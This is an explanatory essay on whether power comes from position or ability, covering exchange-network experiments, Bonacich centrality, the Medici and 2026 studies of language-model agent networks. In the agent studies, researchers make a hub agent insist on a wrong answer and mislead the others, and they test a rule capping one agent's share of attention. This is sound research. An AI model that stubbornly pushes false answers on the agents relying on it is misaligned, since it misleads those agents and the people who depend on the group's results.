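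Being in the middle doesn't help C here, because B1 and B2 are not trying to reach each other and so nothing passes through C. C has two possible partners while each A has only one, but both of C's partners have another possible partner.

The rule about deals matters as much as the links. If everyone could make two deals a round, all four pairs could trade and nobody would be left out, so the Bs would lose their advantage even though the line hadn't changed.

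### What people did in the laboratory

Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi tested a network of this kind with human participants in 1983. *Social Exchange Networks*, a 2016 review of such experiments by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, describes their design as the one that became standard. Participants are randomly assigned positions, which they keep throughout. They exchange offers and counteroffers until they agree or run out of time, and a pair that fails to agree earns nothing. Cook and her colleagues also restricted what participants knew about the network and other people's earnings, to reduce the effect of any preference for equal shares.

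Their network had one more link than the plain line. The two As could also trade with each other, but for only 8 points instead of 24, so this was a poor alternative to trading with a B.

The Bs earned an average of 13.97 of the 24 points when they dealt with C and 15.43 when they dealt with an A. That left about 10 points for C and 8.6 for an A. The person in the middle did worse than the people on either side, as the theory predicts, but the Bs fell far short of taking all the points. In computer simulations of the same network, the Bs earned more, averaging 16.96 and 17.94 respectively. In simulations of networks with seven, ten and thirteen positions, the positions next to the centre again earned the most.

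Random assignment makes this experiment an unusually clean version of half the swap test. Good bargainers were as likely to be placed at C as at a B, so the difference in average earnings must come from position. It does not show how much a good bargainer could have earned at C, because the researchers did not vary skill.

In 1988 Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed a way to predict, without running an experiment, who would be strong in a network. Their *graph-theoretic power index* counts the separate paths leading out from a person, adding those of odd length and subtracting those of even length. They reasoned that someone one step away is a possible partner, someone two steps away is a rival for that partner, and someone three steps away might lure the rival elsewhere.

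B1 has two people one step away, one person two steps away and one three steps away, so its index is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The index for C is 2 − 2 = 0, and for A1 it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The index correctly ranks the Bs highest, but it doesn't explain why C earned slightly more than the As in the 1983 experiment.

Some positions are only a little better than others. In a line of four, A1 – B1 – B2 – A2, everyone can have a partner, but if the Bs deal with each other, both As miss out. If people chose neighbours at random and tried again until no more deals were possible, the Bs would always trade and each A would miss a quarter of the rounds. Markovsky, Skvoretz and colleagues (1993), in *The seeds of weak power*, extended the theory to cases like this and, in their experiments, found the small advantages it predicted.

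The number of links a person has, called their degree, is a poor guide to their power. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 1995 model that gave extra weight to degree and at first made the most exact predictions. But when Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, the version of the model that ignored degree came first, and a theory descended from Emerson's came ninth. Willer had helped to develop the winning model, so a comparison by outsiders would be more convincing. Emanuelson (2005) had already found, with data from eight networks, that extra links did not increase what an advantaged person earned.

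These results come from a narrow setting. The theories' predictions become hard to calculate for more than about twelve people, and participants usually made binding agreements on how to divide a fixed number of points. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares such bargaining with exchanges in which people do each other favours without knowing whether they will get anything back. It predicted that people would exploit their position less when exchanging favours, and a laboratory test partly supported this. A department that informally shares its AI system with another department might therefore exploit its position less than a company selling access under contract, even if the recipient had equally few alternatives in both cases.

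Weak parties can also join forces. Cook and Gillmore let the two weaker members of three-person networks form a coalition against the stronger one. The weaker members did so more often when the imbalance was larger, and when they formed a coalition, the profits were almost equal.

### Why the sign of beta matters

The sociologist Phillip Bonacich wanted one measure that could explain both why C does well with gossip and why C does badly in bargaining. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, proposed that each neighbour should add a fixed amount α to a person's score, plus β times the neighbour's own score:

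cᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ(α + βcⱼ)

In matrix form, with I for the identity matrix and **1** for a column of ones, this is

c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R**1**

Changing α only rescales everybody's score, whereas β determines how much a neighbour's standing matters and in which direction. With α = 1, the line of five gives these scores:

| | β = +0.3 | β = 0 | β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.38 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Each B | 3.97 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
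| Each A | 2.19 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

When β is zero, the measure is just degree, and C and the Bs have the same score. Well-connected neighbours raise a person's score when β is positive, which puts C first, and lower it when β is negative. If β is −0.3, each B contributes only 1 − 0.3 × 1.51, or about 0.55, to C's score. Each B gains more from its own neighbours, an A and C, because their positions are weaker.

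A positive β suits networks in which people pass things on. Bonacich shows that it can stand for the probability that someone who hears a message repeats it to any given neighbour. C's 4.38 is then the average number of messages sent when C tells both Bs something and everyone who hears it has a 30% chance of repeating it to each neighbour, including the one they heard it from. A negative β suits bargaining in which one deal rules out another. Having neighbours with few other options helps there, which is Emerson's point about alternatives applied to a whole network.

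With β = −0.3, C also scores higher than the As. This matches the 1983 experiment, in which C earned more than the As, a result Cook and her colleagues had not predicted.

The size of β matters too. In one of Bonacich's examples, a boss has one subordinate, a middle manager, who has two subordinates. With α = 1, the boss scores 1 + 2β and the manager scores 2. If β is below 0.5, the manager ranks higher because she gives orders to more people directly. If β is above 0.5, the boss ranks higher because the manager is likely to pass on the boss's orders.

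The right β depends on what the links are for, which a drawing of the network doesn't show. Rodan (2020), in *Choosing the ‘β’ Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, finds that the choice hardly matters in dense networks with few chains and few people who have only one link. In the line of five, which is a chain with such a person at each end, the choice reverses the ranking.

Bonacich also mentions American railroads around 1900. The companies at the centre of the whole network of shared directors were not especially important, because power lay in separate business communities, each with its own centre. A company could be central to the whole network by sitting between these communities without leading any of them.

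Bonacich warns that the measure is based only on the network and excludes factors such as whether one person is selling something better than another. He thought it could be very misleading unless the members were equal in such respects. A centrality score for an AI system therefore can't show that position matters more than ability, because the formula doesn't include ability.

### The Medici and other brokers

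In fifteenth-century Florence, a central position in the network did go with power. Cosimo de' Medici dominated the city's politics from 1434, although the rival Strozzi family had about 40% more wealth than the Medici, according to the tax records of 1427. In 1993, the political scientists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell explained the Medici's success by studying the marriages, business dealings and other ties among the city's leading families.

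Researchers often use a small part of these data, which covers fifteen families connected by marriage. The Medici had marriage ties to six of the others and the Strozzi to four. The gap in betweenness was much wider, since the Medici lay on an average of 52% of the shortest paths between any two other families and the Strozzi on 10%. Some of the families tied to the Strozzi had also married one another, so they could reach each other without the Strozzi. The Acciaiuoli, by contrast, had no marriage tie in this group except to the Medici.

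Padgett and Ansell argued that this made the Medici's party easier to lead. Its members had little to do with one another and cooperated through the Medici. Their opponents had many ties among themselves and several men who could claim to lead. In September 1434, when Rinaldo degli Albizzi called his allies to arms to stop the city government from recalling Cosimo from exile, Palla Strozzi and others held back. Cosimo returned and his enemies went into exile.

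The story might instead show how skilful Cosimo was. Padgett and Ansell themselves stress that rivals found it hard to tell what he wanted, which kept his options open. They didn't think he had designed the network, much of which came from earlier marriages and from quarrels within the elite, but a less skilful man might have wasted it. Ability may also have helped to create the position, since families tend to seek marriages with families that are doing well. The Medici bank may explain some of their power too. Florence is a single case, so no one can test whether Palla Strozzi would have done as well in Cosimo's place.

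The sociologist Ronald Burt studied the same kind of position in modern companies. He used the term *structural hole* for a gap between groups that have little contact. Someone who knows people on both sides can hear news earlier, combine ideas that neither group has put together, and sometimes play one side off against the other. In a 2004 study, Burt asked 673 supply-chain managers at a large American electronics company for ideas to improve their work, and had senior managers rate the ideas. Managers whose contacts reached across structural holes tended to have better-rated ideas, better pay, and more promotions.

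Unlike the participants Cook and her colleagues studied, the company's managers were not assigned their contacts at random, so people with good ideas may get to know more groups. The study fits the claim that brokerage helps, but it does not show how much a mediocre manager with the same contacts would benefit.

Brokers can also lose their position quickly. In the line of five, a single new link between B1 and B2 cuts C's betweenness from 4 to 0, since nobody then needs C to reach anyone else. The Bs face the same risk when they bargain. If A1 and A2 could deal with each other for the full 24 points, the line would become a ring in which everybody had two possible partners and the Bs had no advantage. In simulations by Bonacich, dissatisfied participants looked for new partners in this way, but only networks with very unequal power proved unstable, so modest advantages could last.

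### A busy model that anyone can leave

Suppose 900 companies have built software that needs a language model. Two models, M and N, do the job equally well, and any company can switch between them in an afternoon by changing a setting. M serves 500 of the companies and N serves 400. Each provider has enough computers for 600. (These numbers are invented.)

M is weak, even though a map of this traffic would show it as the biggest hub. If M's provider raised its price by a tenth, companies could move to N, which has room for 200 more. The companies are like the Bs in the bargaining game, because each can always find a partner and the providers compete for their business. The hospitals' payments model from earlier handles far less traffic than M, but it has more power over each supplier, who has no other way to get paid.

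A provider's power also depends on how many customers could switch at once, not just on each customer's switching costs. If M went offline for a week, all 500 of its customers would need a new model at the same time, but N could take only 200, leaving 300 without one. An auditor who asked the companies one by one could miss this, because each could truthfully say that it would be able to switch on an ordinary day. M's provider may therefore have little power to charge any one customer more, but a good deal of power if it can credibly threaten to stop serving everyone.

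Rising demand can also shift power to the providers. If the number of companies grows from 900 to 1,400 while the two providers still have room for only 1,200, 200 companies must go without. The companies then have to outbid one another, and both providers can raise their prices. Neither model's weights have changed, and switching is as easy as before for any company that can find a free place. In ordinary times, though, M's customers have an alternative, unlike the Iranian banks that SWIFT disconnected.

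As with the accounting firm's supplier, M's provider would also gain power if M could do a valuable task that N could not, no matter how much room N had.

Even a hub that people can easily leave may influence what they do. Becker (2020), in *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions*, simulated 1,000 people choosing among competing conventions, such as rival technologies, where each person benefits from using what their neighbours use. Each person started with a different option and had 20 links on average. The group settled on the best available option in about 70% of runs when links were spread evenly, but in only about 15% when a few people had most of the links, because well-connected people could spread their option even if it was inferior.

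Because the simulation handed out the options at random, the hubs' influence came from their position and not from having better ideas. Something similar could happen if M suggested the same mediocre software library to all 500 of its customers. Many other programs might come to work only with that library, and M's suggestion would then have set a standard for the whole industry. M's provider would still be unable to raise its price, because customers could easily leave. In Dahl's terms, pricing and software standards are different scopes of power, so M could be weak in one and strong in the other. Becker's result comes from a simulation with simple rules, and companies might compare libraries more carefully than the simulated people compare options.

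### Telling a strong hub from a weak one

*An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* (2013), a survey of one research programme on exchange, lists seven structural conditions that affect power, including exclusion. Another, *inclusion*, applies when someone must complete several deals to benefit from any. A clinic that needs a model, a cloud provider and a records system to work together is vulnerable to each supplier, even if none has many customers. *Ordering* applies when deals must happen in a fixed sequence, as when a claimant must get past a chatbot to reach a human official.

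Traffic figures reveal none of this. To judge how strong an AI hub is, an auditor would need to find out:

- what the links carry, since a hub that spreads information calls for a positive β and one that competes for business may call for a negative β;
- how many suppliers each user can deal with at once, and how many it needs before it gets any benefit;
- who would be left without a service if the hub refused them, and whether the alternatives have room for one user or for all of them on the same day;
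- how much worse the alternatives are at the task, which is where the system's ability comes in;
- how long it would take people to build a way around the hub, and whether the weaker parties could negotiate together in the meantime;
- whether the hub became powerful after it got its position or had already attracted users by being better, as the Medici may have attracted marriages.

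## In network experiments with AI agents, does ability or position decide influence?

Researchers can test whether ability or position decides influence among AI agents, which are language models that follow instructions and exchange messages. They can put a strong model at the edge of a network and a weak one in the middle, then swap them, which is impossible with historical figures such as Cosimo de' Medici and Palla Strozzi.

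Experiments of this kind began with much simpler programs. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2017) set up networks of 20 players who each had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. In most networks, three players were bots and the rest were people. When the bots sat in central places and occasionally chose a colour at random, the median time to solve the puzzle fell by 55.6%. The randomness helped free groups from choices that suited a few neighbours but blocked a solution for everyone. A program with hardly any skill could therefore help a group a lot from a central position, provided it sometimes chose at random.

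The 2026 experiments with language models are still preprints, and most of them vary either the model or its position but not both.

### Different models in the same position

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the same position and varied the model. Of the 24 agents, eight ran on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one, all from the same family. The agents played a naming game in which each remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. The labels were meaningless strings such as "fmhja", and at the start each agent's memory contained only its own model's label. A computer repeatedly picked two agents at random. One said a label, and the other added it to its memory and dropped the oldest one. Influence was measured by which model's label the whole group ended up using.

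By chance alone, each model would get a third of the wins. In all seven model families, with 108 games in each, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78% of its family's games. When three models of similar size from different families played each other, they won 39%, 36% and 25%, which is not clearly different from chance.

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how consistently an agent repeats what it has mostly heard. With two labels, if a share *m* of an agent's memory is one label, their formula for the probability of saying that label is

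x = m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

where *w* measures how strongly the agent favours the majority. If 60% of the memory is "fmhja" and *w* is zero, the agent says "fmhja" 60% of the time. With the value fitted to the smallest Gemma model it does so 72% of the time, and with the largest model's value 77%. The small difference matters because the agents speak hundreds of times. The large model's agents keep repeating their label while the others waver.

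Minegishi and colleagues estimated *w* from the same games it is supposed to explain, so the good fit is not an independent prediction. They conjecture that larger models are more consistent because they learn better from examples in their instructions.

Since everything else was equal, the influence must have come from something about the models, but it may not have been skill in the ordinary sense. In this game, agents gain influence by sticking to one name, and the larger models did this more consistently. A one-line program that always said "fmhja" would be more consistent than any language model, and Minegishi and colleagues cite an earlier naming game in which a minority of such scripted agents overturned an established convention.

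Memory length also affected how much the choice of model mattered. In groups of 24 Gemma agents, the largest model won 42% of games when agents remembered six labels and 83% when they remembered 20. Partners met at random, so no agent had a more central position than another, and the experiment does not show whether a small model could have won from the centre of a network.

### The same model in different positions

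Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) did the reverse in *ValueFlow*. They used one model, Qwen3-8B, for every agent in a network and varied which agent they disturbed. The agents answered yes-or-no questions about values such as self-discipline or social power, and another language model scored each answer from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (endorses it). The researchers pushed one agent towards an extreme by adding slanted answers to what it read, then measured how far the agents at the end of the network moved relative to the size of the push. If they push an agent from 5 towards 10 and the two final agents move by 2 points and 1 point, the average movement is 1.5 points and the network's score is 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3.

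Across chains, trees, stars and denser networks, disturbing an agent had more effect when that agent had routes to more of the final agents. Some of this is true by definition, because an agent with no route to the final agents cannot affect them. Still, agents with identical weights differed in influence.

In a separate test, one agent read five others' answers, and the researchers varied which model that agent ran on. When the average of the five answers shifted by one point, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters shifted its own answer by 0.32 points on average, and a Gemma model with 27 billion shifted by 0.61. So an agent's influence depends partly on which agent it is influencing, as Dahl's definition of power implies. Influence also fades as it passes from agent to agent. If those figures held at every step, a chain of three Gemma agents would pass on about 22% of a shift, and a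 chain of three Llama agents about 3%.

A hub can also gain or lose influence without any change in its links. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, gave groups of identical Qwen agents puzzles that no agent could solve alone. In one, a research team must flee a chemical spill. The facts that every agent knows favour going to Maple Lodge, but one agent knows that the road there has washed out. The researchers made the hub insist on a wrong answer and ignore everyone else. The other agents each saw little except the hub's message in the narrow setting, and messages from nearly everyone in the wide setting.

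| Share of groups of eight that got the right answer | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hub insists on a wrong answer | 8% | 73% |
| Hub behaves normally | 58% | 72% |

A stubborn agent at the hub lowered the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points when agents read narrowly and had essentially no effect when they read widely. Its weights and links were the same in both cases, so a centrality score based on who can send messages to whom would also have been the same. The researchers did not test a stubborn agent at the edge. In the narrow setting, it would have had little chance to mislead anyone because the software would have hidden its messages.

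Running the followers on a larger model gave groups little protection from a wrong leader. In a simpler task, groups had to estimate a number while a leader at the centre gave a wrong one. With narrow reading, the average error was 57.6 for followers on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 46.5 for those on a 7-billion-parameter model. When agents on the smallest model could read widely, their error fell to 8.7. The errors for the sizes in between followed no steady pattern. All of these models are small by current standards, so a stronger one might have noticed that the leader was wrong.

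### A measure that could not vary with the model

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for the importance of position. They studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where 93.5% of posts got no reply, and concluded that such groups are limited by how the agents are connected rather than by how intelligent they are.

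Lu and colleagues' evidence includes an experiment with 22 models from ten companies, which scored how equally the members of a discussion group took part on a scale from 0 to 1. All 22 models scored exactly 0 when the agents talked in random pairs and close to 1 when they talked in groups of three or five. They treat this agreement across models as evidence that the effect of structure is universal.

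But the score could hardly have varied with the model, because the researchers' protocol fixed who talked to whom, and the score describes that pattern. Lu and colleagues accept that the protocol determines the score, and they write that structure determines which group outcomes are possible but not which one occurs.

Their other measure, which could vary, was the share of agents that came to support a norm under discussion. Under identical conditions, this share ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4. This is strong evidence that the model matters, but not necessarily its ability, because Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small model, also reached about 1.

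Lu and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of structure, from 1,040 simulations in which agents followed simple rules instead of using language models. When 5% of agents held a norm at the start, it spread to 91% of agents who met in pairs but only 2% of agents who met in threes. When 15% held it at the start, it spread to 97% of agents who met in threes. But the groups of three also followed a majority rule, so comparing them with pairs can't separate the effect of group size from that of the decision rule. The simulations also can't compare structure with ability, because all the agents followed the same rules.

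### Strong models at hubs and at the edge

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested strong and weak models in different positions on the same network. The agents worked on a colouring puzzle like the one Shirado and Christakis had given to people. Two agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and the rest on one with 1.5 billion. The researchers placed the two stronger agents at either the two best-connected points or the two worst-connected ones, then counted clashes, meaning links between two agents that had chosen the same colour.

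Networks of 16 agents averaged 9.3 clashes when the strong agents were at the hubs and 15.1 when they were at the edge. Putting them at the hubs instead of the edge reduced clashes by 1.5 with eight agents and by 10.6 with 50.

Unlike the hospital example, this design can be used to test whether ability and position add or multiply. Suppose two agents have abilities of 3 and 1, and two positions are worth 4 and 1. If ability and position add, the total is 9 whichever agent goes where. If they multiply, the total is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 with the abler agent in the better position, and 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 with the agents swapped. In these networks, moving the strong agents made a large difference, which a pure sum would not predict.

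Some of that product comes from the number of neighbours each agent has. A bad choice by a hub with ten neighbours can cause ten clashes, compared with at most two for an agent with two neighbours. The strong agents may have helped just by making fewer mistakes where mistakes could cause the most clashes, without getting anyone else to change colour. In that case the experiment shows *power to* solve a problem but gives little evidence about *power over* other agents.

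Larger networks also have more links on which a clash can occur, so the growth from 1.5 to 10.6 is less dramatic than it looks. In the usual way of building these networks, each new agent links to two existing ones, which gives 12 links among eight agents and 96 among 50. On that count, the advantage is about an eighth of all links with eight agents, a fifth with 16, where it peaks, and a ninth with 50. But two strong agents are a quarter of the smallest group and only 4% of the largest. A similar proportional benefit from so few strong agents is still impressive, and it is possible because the hubs of a large network have many neighbours.

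The advantage shrank in a *small-world* network, in which most agents have about the same number of links and a few links are long shortcuts. With 16 agents, putting the strong ones at the best-connected points reduced clashes by only 2.2. With 32 agents, there were 2.9 more clashes when the strong agents held those positions. Liu and colleagues call this reversal suggestive, because they did not keep the results of individual runs and cannot rule out chance. A smaller advantage makes sense either way, since a network without real hubs has no especially good place to put a strong agent.

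Another experiment used a coding project in which each agent's work counted separately. Putting the strong agent in the central position raised the score by 0.61 in one run and lowered it by 0.58 in another, so position had no reliable effect.

The puzzles about pooling clues also suggest that ability and position multiply each other's effects. When agents began to read widely, the share of right answers rose by 65 percentage points with Qwen (from 8% to 73%) but by only 25 with a Llama model of similar size (from 2% to 27%). With narrow reading, both models did poorly because they were mostly copying a hub that was wrong. Once agents could see everyone's clues, the model's ability to combine them mattered.

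### When agents choose their own links

In all of these experiments, the researchers designed the network or generated it at random. Outside a laboratory, able people and systems often attract connections, which is one explanation for the Medici's success. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let the network grow partly through the agents' own choices.

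Zhang and Krishnamurthy began with four agents, two of each type, and ran 100 steps, each with an even chance of adding another agent. The abstract describes 100 agents, but the default settings would produce about 54. At each step, a computer picked pairs of agents, sometimes including a newcomer. One agent in each pair wrote a paragraph arguing that the two should work together. The other decided whether to accept, and how much text, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning to allow. They measured a type's influence as the communication it sent divided by the communication it received.

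When the two types of agent differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model generally became more influential. This happened with GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version, and with large and small Llama models. But influence also differed when all the agents ran on the same Gemini model and only their instructions varied. Agents told to explain generally had more influence than those told to verify, and agents told to argue for a claim had more than those told to argue against it.

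The researchers then tested the two effects against each other by giving the favoured roles to an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the other roles to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The weaker model still generally came out ahead. Roles count as position because an agent's instructions would not be copied along with its weights. Position therefore outweighed ability here, at least for the gap in ability between these two models.

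The first result, in which stronger models became central, may also be partly due to position. The instructions told each agent which model the other was running on and asked it to judge which agent was more reliable. An agent might therefore have accepted GPT-4.1 because it trusted the name, not because of anything the model wrote. Swapping the names while leaving the models in place would test this. If the links followed the names, reputation would explain them.

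The procedure also helped whichever type was already ahead, because the computer was more likely to offer a type as a partner if it had already attracted a lot of communication. Suppose that after 40 steps there are 24 agents, half of each type, and one type has received 60% of all communication. Under the default settings, the computer would pick that type as the receiving partner 58% of the time. A small early lead could therefore last even if the agents no longer preferred either type.

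Whether a concentrated network is a problem depends on how reliable its central agents are. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy held the finished networks fixed and ran five more rounds of discussion, both true and false claims spread further if they started with central agents. Reducing the messages from the favoured role to the other role modestly improved answers when the favoured agents were less reliable, but made answers worse when those agents were more reliable.

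### Bargaining needs its own test

These tasks involve passing on information or coordinating, where a central position tends to help. It may not help in bargaining, as the people in the middle of the line of five found.

Even with only two parties, position can matter a great deal. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two fully rational parties who take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every round of delay. If a pound one round later is worth δ₁ to the party who makes the first offer and δ₂ to the other, the first party's share is

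(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Suppose a pound next round is worth 90p now to a patient buyer and 80p to a seller who needs cash. The buyer gets 71% of the gains from the deal by making the first offer and 64% if the seller makes it. If both were as patient as the buyer, whoever went first would get 53%. Being more patient than the other party therefore helps more here than going first. Neither advantage comes from skill, because the model assumes that both parties reason perfectly.

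Real language models do not reason perfectly, so ability could matter as well. To find out how much, researchers would have each model play both buyer and seller, make the first offer half the time, and lose a lot from delay in some games and little in others. If they tested the stronger model only as a buyer that loses little from delay, they could easily mistake the advantage of its position for skill.

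### Why the results differ

The effect of a hub depends on how much the other agents need it. In the clue-pooling puzzles, no agent could find the answer alone, and a stubborn hub lowered accuracy by 50 points when agents read narrowly. Liu and colleagues also tested a debate in which each agent had all the information and started from its own answer, and a wrong hub lowered accuracy by only 5 points, from 35% to 30%. The difference fits Emerson's account of dependence, but the comparison is not clean because the debate also used a different kind of network, with no single bottleneck.

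Influence also depends on whether agents can recognise a good answer. In the naming game no label was better than any other, so stubbornness could decide the result. Minegishi and colleagues cite work on groups answering questions that have a right answer, in which the agents with the correct answer influence the others most. They also cite a study in which teams of different models beat their best member when good reasoning was easy to recognise. When it was not, plausible mistakes crowded out correct reasoning. A strong model at the edge of a network may therefore prevail if it can show that it is right, for example by pointing to a failed software test, but it has a harder time if the others have to take its word for it.

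The studies also count different things as influence. Minegishi and colleagues count whose label wins, *ValueFlow* measures how far other agents' answers move, and Zhang and Krishnamurthy compare how much communication an agent sends and receives. An agent that sends many messages nobody acts on would score well on the last measure and badly on the other two.

The result also depends on how large a difference in ability or position researchers choose to test. Liu and colleagues gave the hub in their puzzles a weight of 1 and every other agent a weight of 0.15, so position was bound to matter. If they had given the hub a weight of 0.2 and compared a tiny model with the best one available, ability would probably have looked more important. The comparison of the two claims offices had the same limit. There is no natural way to match the size of a gap between two models to the size of a gap between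 two positions.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In these experiments, the researchers simply assign each agent its position. For a model to hold a position in a hospital, somebody has to sign the contract, connect the model to the accounts and take the blame if it pays a forged invoice. The experiments do not show which systems would get such a position, or how they would keep it after a mistake. Zhang and Krishnamurthy come closest to showing this, but their agents risked nothing by accepting a bad partner.

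The experiments are also too short for embeddedness to develop. When a run ends, the researchers can replace every agent without disrupting anything. In its first week, the benefits software that the British government later found hard to remove would have looked as easy to remove as any other program.

The experiments also leave out law. An agent cannot demand a message it has no access to, and a group that the hub has misled has no court or regulator to turn to. No agent owns the network or holds a licence to run it.

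The researchers had more power than any of the agents because they could impose rules by changing their software. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that limits how much of the group's attention one agent can take up. In the groups of eight with narrow reading, the rule raised the share of right answers from 8% to 67%, even though the hub kept giving the wrong answer. A hospital that wanted to limit its payments model in the same way might need the supplier's consent, and a supplier that profits from being at the centre would have a reason to refuse.

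## What is the case for treating power as a system's own ability?

In the network experiments, researchers could raise or lower a model's influence just by moving it within the network, which seems to favour the view that power comes from position. But some philosophers define power as an ability, which a party has whether or not it acts. On their view, relations and resources may explain why a party has power, but they are not the power itself.

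Peter Morriss gave the fullest defence of this view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). He asked why anyone needs a concept of power, and answered that people use it to plan around one another, hold one another responsible and judge societies. In *Nobody to shoot* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), Lukes calls Morriss's question excellent and says scholars have neglected it.

### Having power and using it

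Morriss thought social scientists kept making two mistakes. One, the *exercise fallacy*, is to equate power with its use. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, connects this fallacy with the complaint that Dahl could find power only where someone visibly exercised it. For example, a bank's fraud filter may block nothing all month because nobody attempts theft. An auditor who measured the filter's power by counting blocked payments would record none, although the filter would have stopped a theft on any day.

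The *vehicle fallacy* equates power with its vehicle, which is whatever gives rise to it. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not the power to make people drunk. Luxembourg's vote in the Council was a vehicle, and under the twelve-vote rule it gave Luxembourg no power. People make this mistake about AI if they rank systems' power by the number of chips they run on, since two systems with the same chips can differ greatly in what they can do. Ranking systems by their access is the same mistake, since a password to the hospitals' accounts is also only a vehicle.

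Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what someone can do in suitable conditions, from *ableness*, which is what they can do in their actual conditions. A pianist on a train has the ability to play a sonata, but she lacks the ableness until she reaches a piano. Similarly, the strong model on the sealed machine has the ability to stop payment on a forged contract, but it lacks the ableness because nobody acts on what it writes. Ableness is therefore roughly intrinsic ability combined with position.

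Which of the two matters depends on the purpose. A supplier with an unpaid invoice needs to know who is able to release the money today. An inspector deciding whether the hospitals may connect the strong model needs to know what abilities the model has, because connecting it would change what it is able to do.

The political scientist Keith Dowding also thinks that power belongs to actors, but he doubts that Morriss's distinction holds up. In *Ableness and ability*, Dowding (1990) considers a five-member committee in which four members have split two against two, so the fifth member's vote decides. Barry had argued that this voter has power as ableness but not as ability, but Dowding argues that she has neither. On a definition he later proposed, other people's preferences cannot add to anyone's power, and she decides the outcome only because the others happen to disagree.

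Abilities also depend on conditions. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, points out that people call an object fragile if it breaks easily at the temperatures in which they handle it, and that a scientific definition of fragility would have to mention temperature. Similarly, a model with the same weights may fix a program in a test where it can run the code, but fail when it can only read it. Any claim about a system's intrinsic ability therefore has to specify a computing budget and a set of tools, which blurs the line between ability and position.

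The philosophers' notion of ability is also much wider than what a system can do with its weights and computing resources. Parietti follows Morriss and Pitkin in holding that every power over someone is a power to do something, a claim Lukes resisted in 1974 and later accepted. A customs officer's power over a driver is the power to stop the lorry. This claim about the concept of power leaves open whether the officer's power comes from his own strength or from the law. Someone could agree with Morriss that power is an ability and still think that an AI system's ability to affect people comes almost entirely from its position.

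### Luck and resources

Dowding distinguishes two kinds of power, in definitions that Lukes and LaDawn Haglund quote and criticise in *Power and Luck*. *Outcome power* is the ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so. *Social power* is the ability to do this by deliberately changing other actors' incentives. A model that translates a manual has outcome power, and one that offers a supplier faster payment in return for a discount has social power. The hospitals' payments model is harder to classify, because suppliers rewrite their invoices to suit it even if it does nothing deliberately.

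Dowding also builds on Barry's distinction between power and luck. He defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other actors want. When other people change their minds, this may change an actor's success but not its power. For example, if Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

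This definition holds the rest of the actual world fixed, including laws, jobs and passwords. Dowding attributes power to the actor, but much of that power would disappear if the actor lost its position.

People are *systematically lucky* if society is arranged so that they get what they want without having to act. Dowding (1991), in *Rational Choice and Political Power*, argues that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky in this way. His examples include capitalists in countries where the electoral system keeps governments from moving to socialism. He suggests that the difference shows when someone challenges a group's interests, because only a powerful group can respond.

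The same test could be applied to an AI system. Suppose a delivery company's scheduling system gets good results because the city lets lorries unload at night. If the city bans night deliveries and the results collapse, the system was lucky. If the system finds another way to get the parcels through, it has outcome power. If it gets shops to accept earlier deliveries by offering them a discount, it has social power.

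Lukes and Haglund reply that people can have power without trying to use it. Like Lindblom, they think capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses. Capitalists' power also varies between countries, as a comparison with Scandinavia shows, so it results from political choices rather than fate. This objection would matter for the scheduling system if most of the city's shops relied on it. Councillors who feared empty shelves might never propose a ban, and there would then be nothing to observe when applying Dowding's test.

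Dowding disagrees with Morriss and argues that there is nothing wrong with measuring power by resources if one measures them relationally, by comparing an actor's resources with those of others. For example, a bidder with £1,000 will beat rivals who have £500 each but lose to a rival who has £2,000. Dowding also mentions research on American state supreme courts, where decisions go with the first voters more often if judges vote in order of seniority than in reverse or random order. Some of the senior judges' success seems to come from voting first.

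Menge raises a more general doubt in *The role of power in social explanation*. To explain events in many different settings, power has to be a stable capacity that does not depend on the details of any one of them. Menge examines attempts to base such a capacity on force, resources and collective acceptance, and finds that all three fail. An AI system's weights are stable, since a copy in another building is identical, but what that copy can get people to do may be completely different.

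### Intelligence and authority

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel restarted this argument about AI in May 2026 with *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government that gives him his authority, while Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

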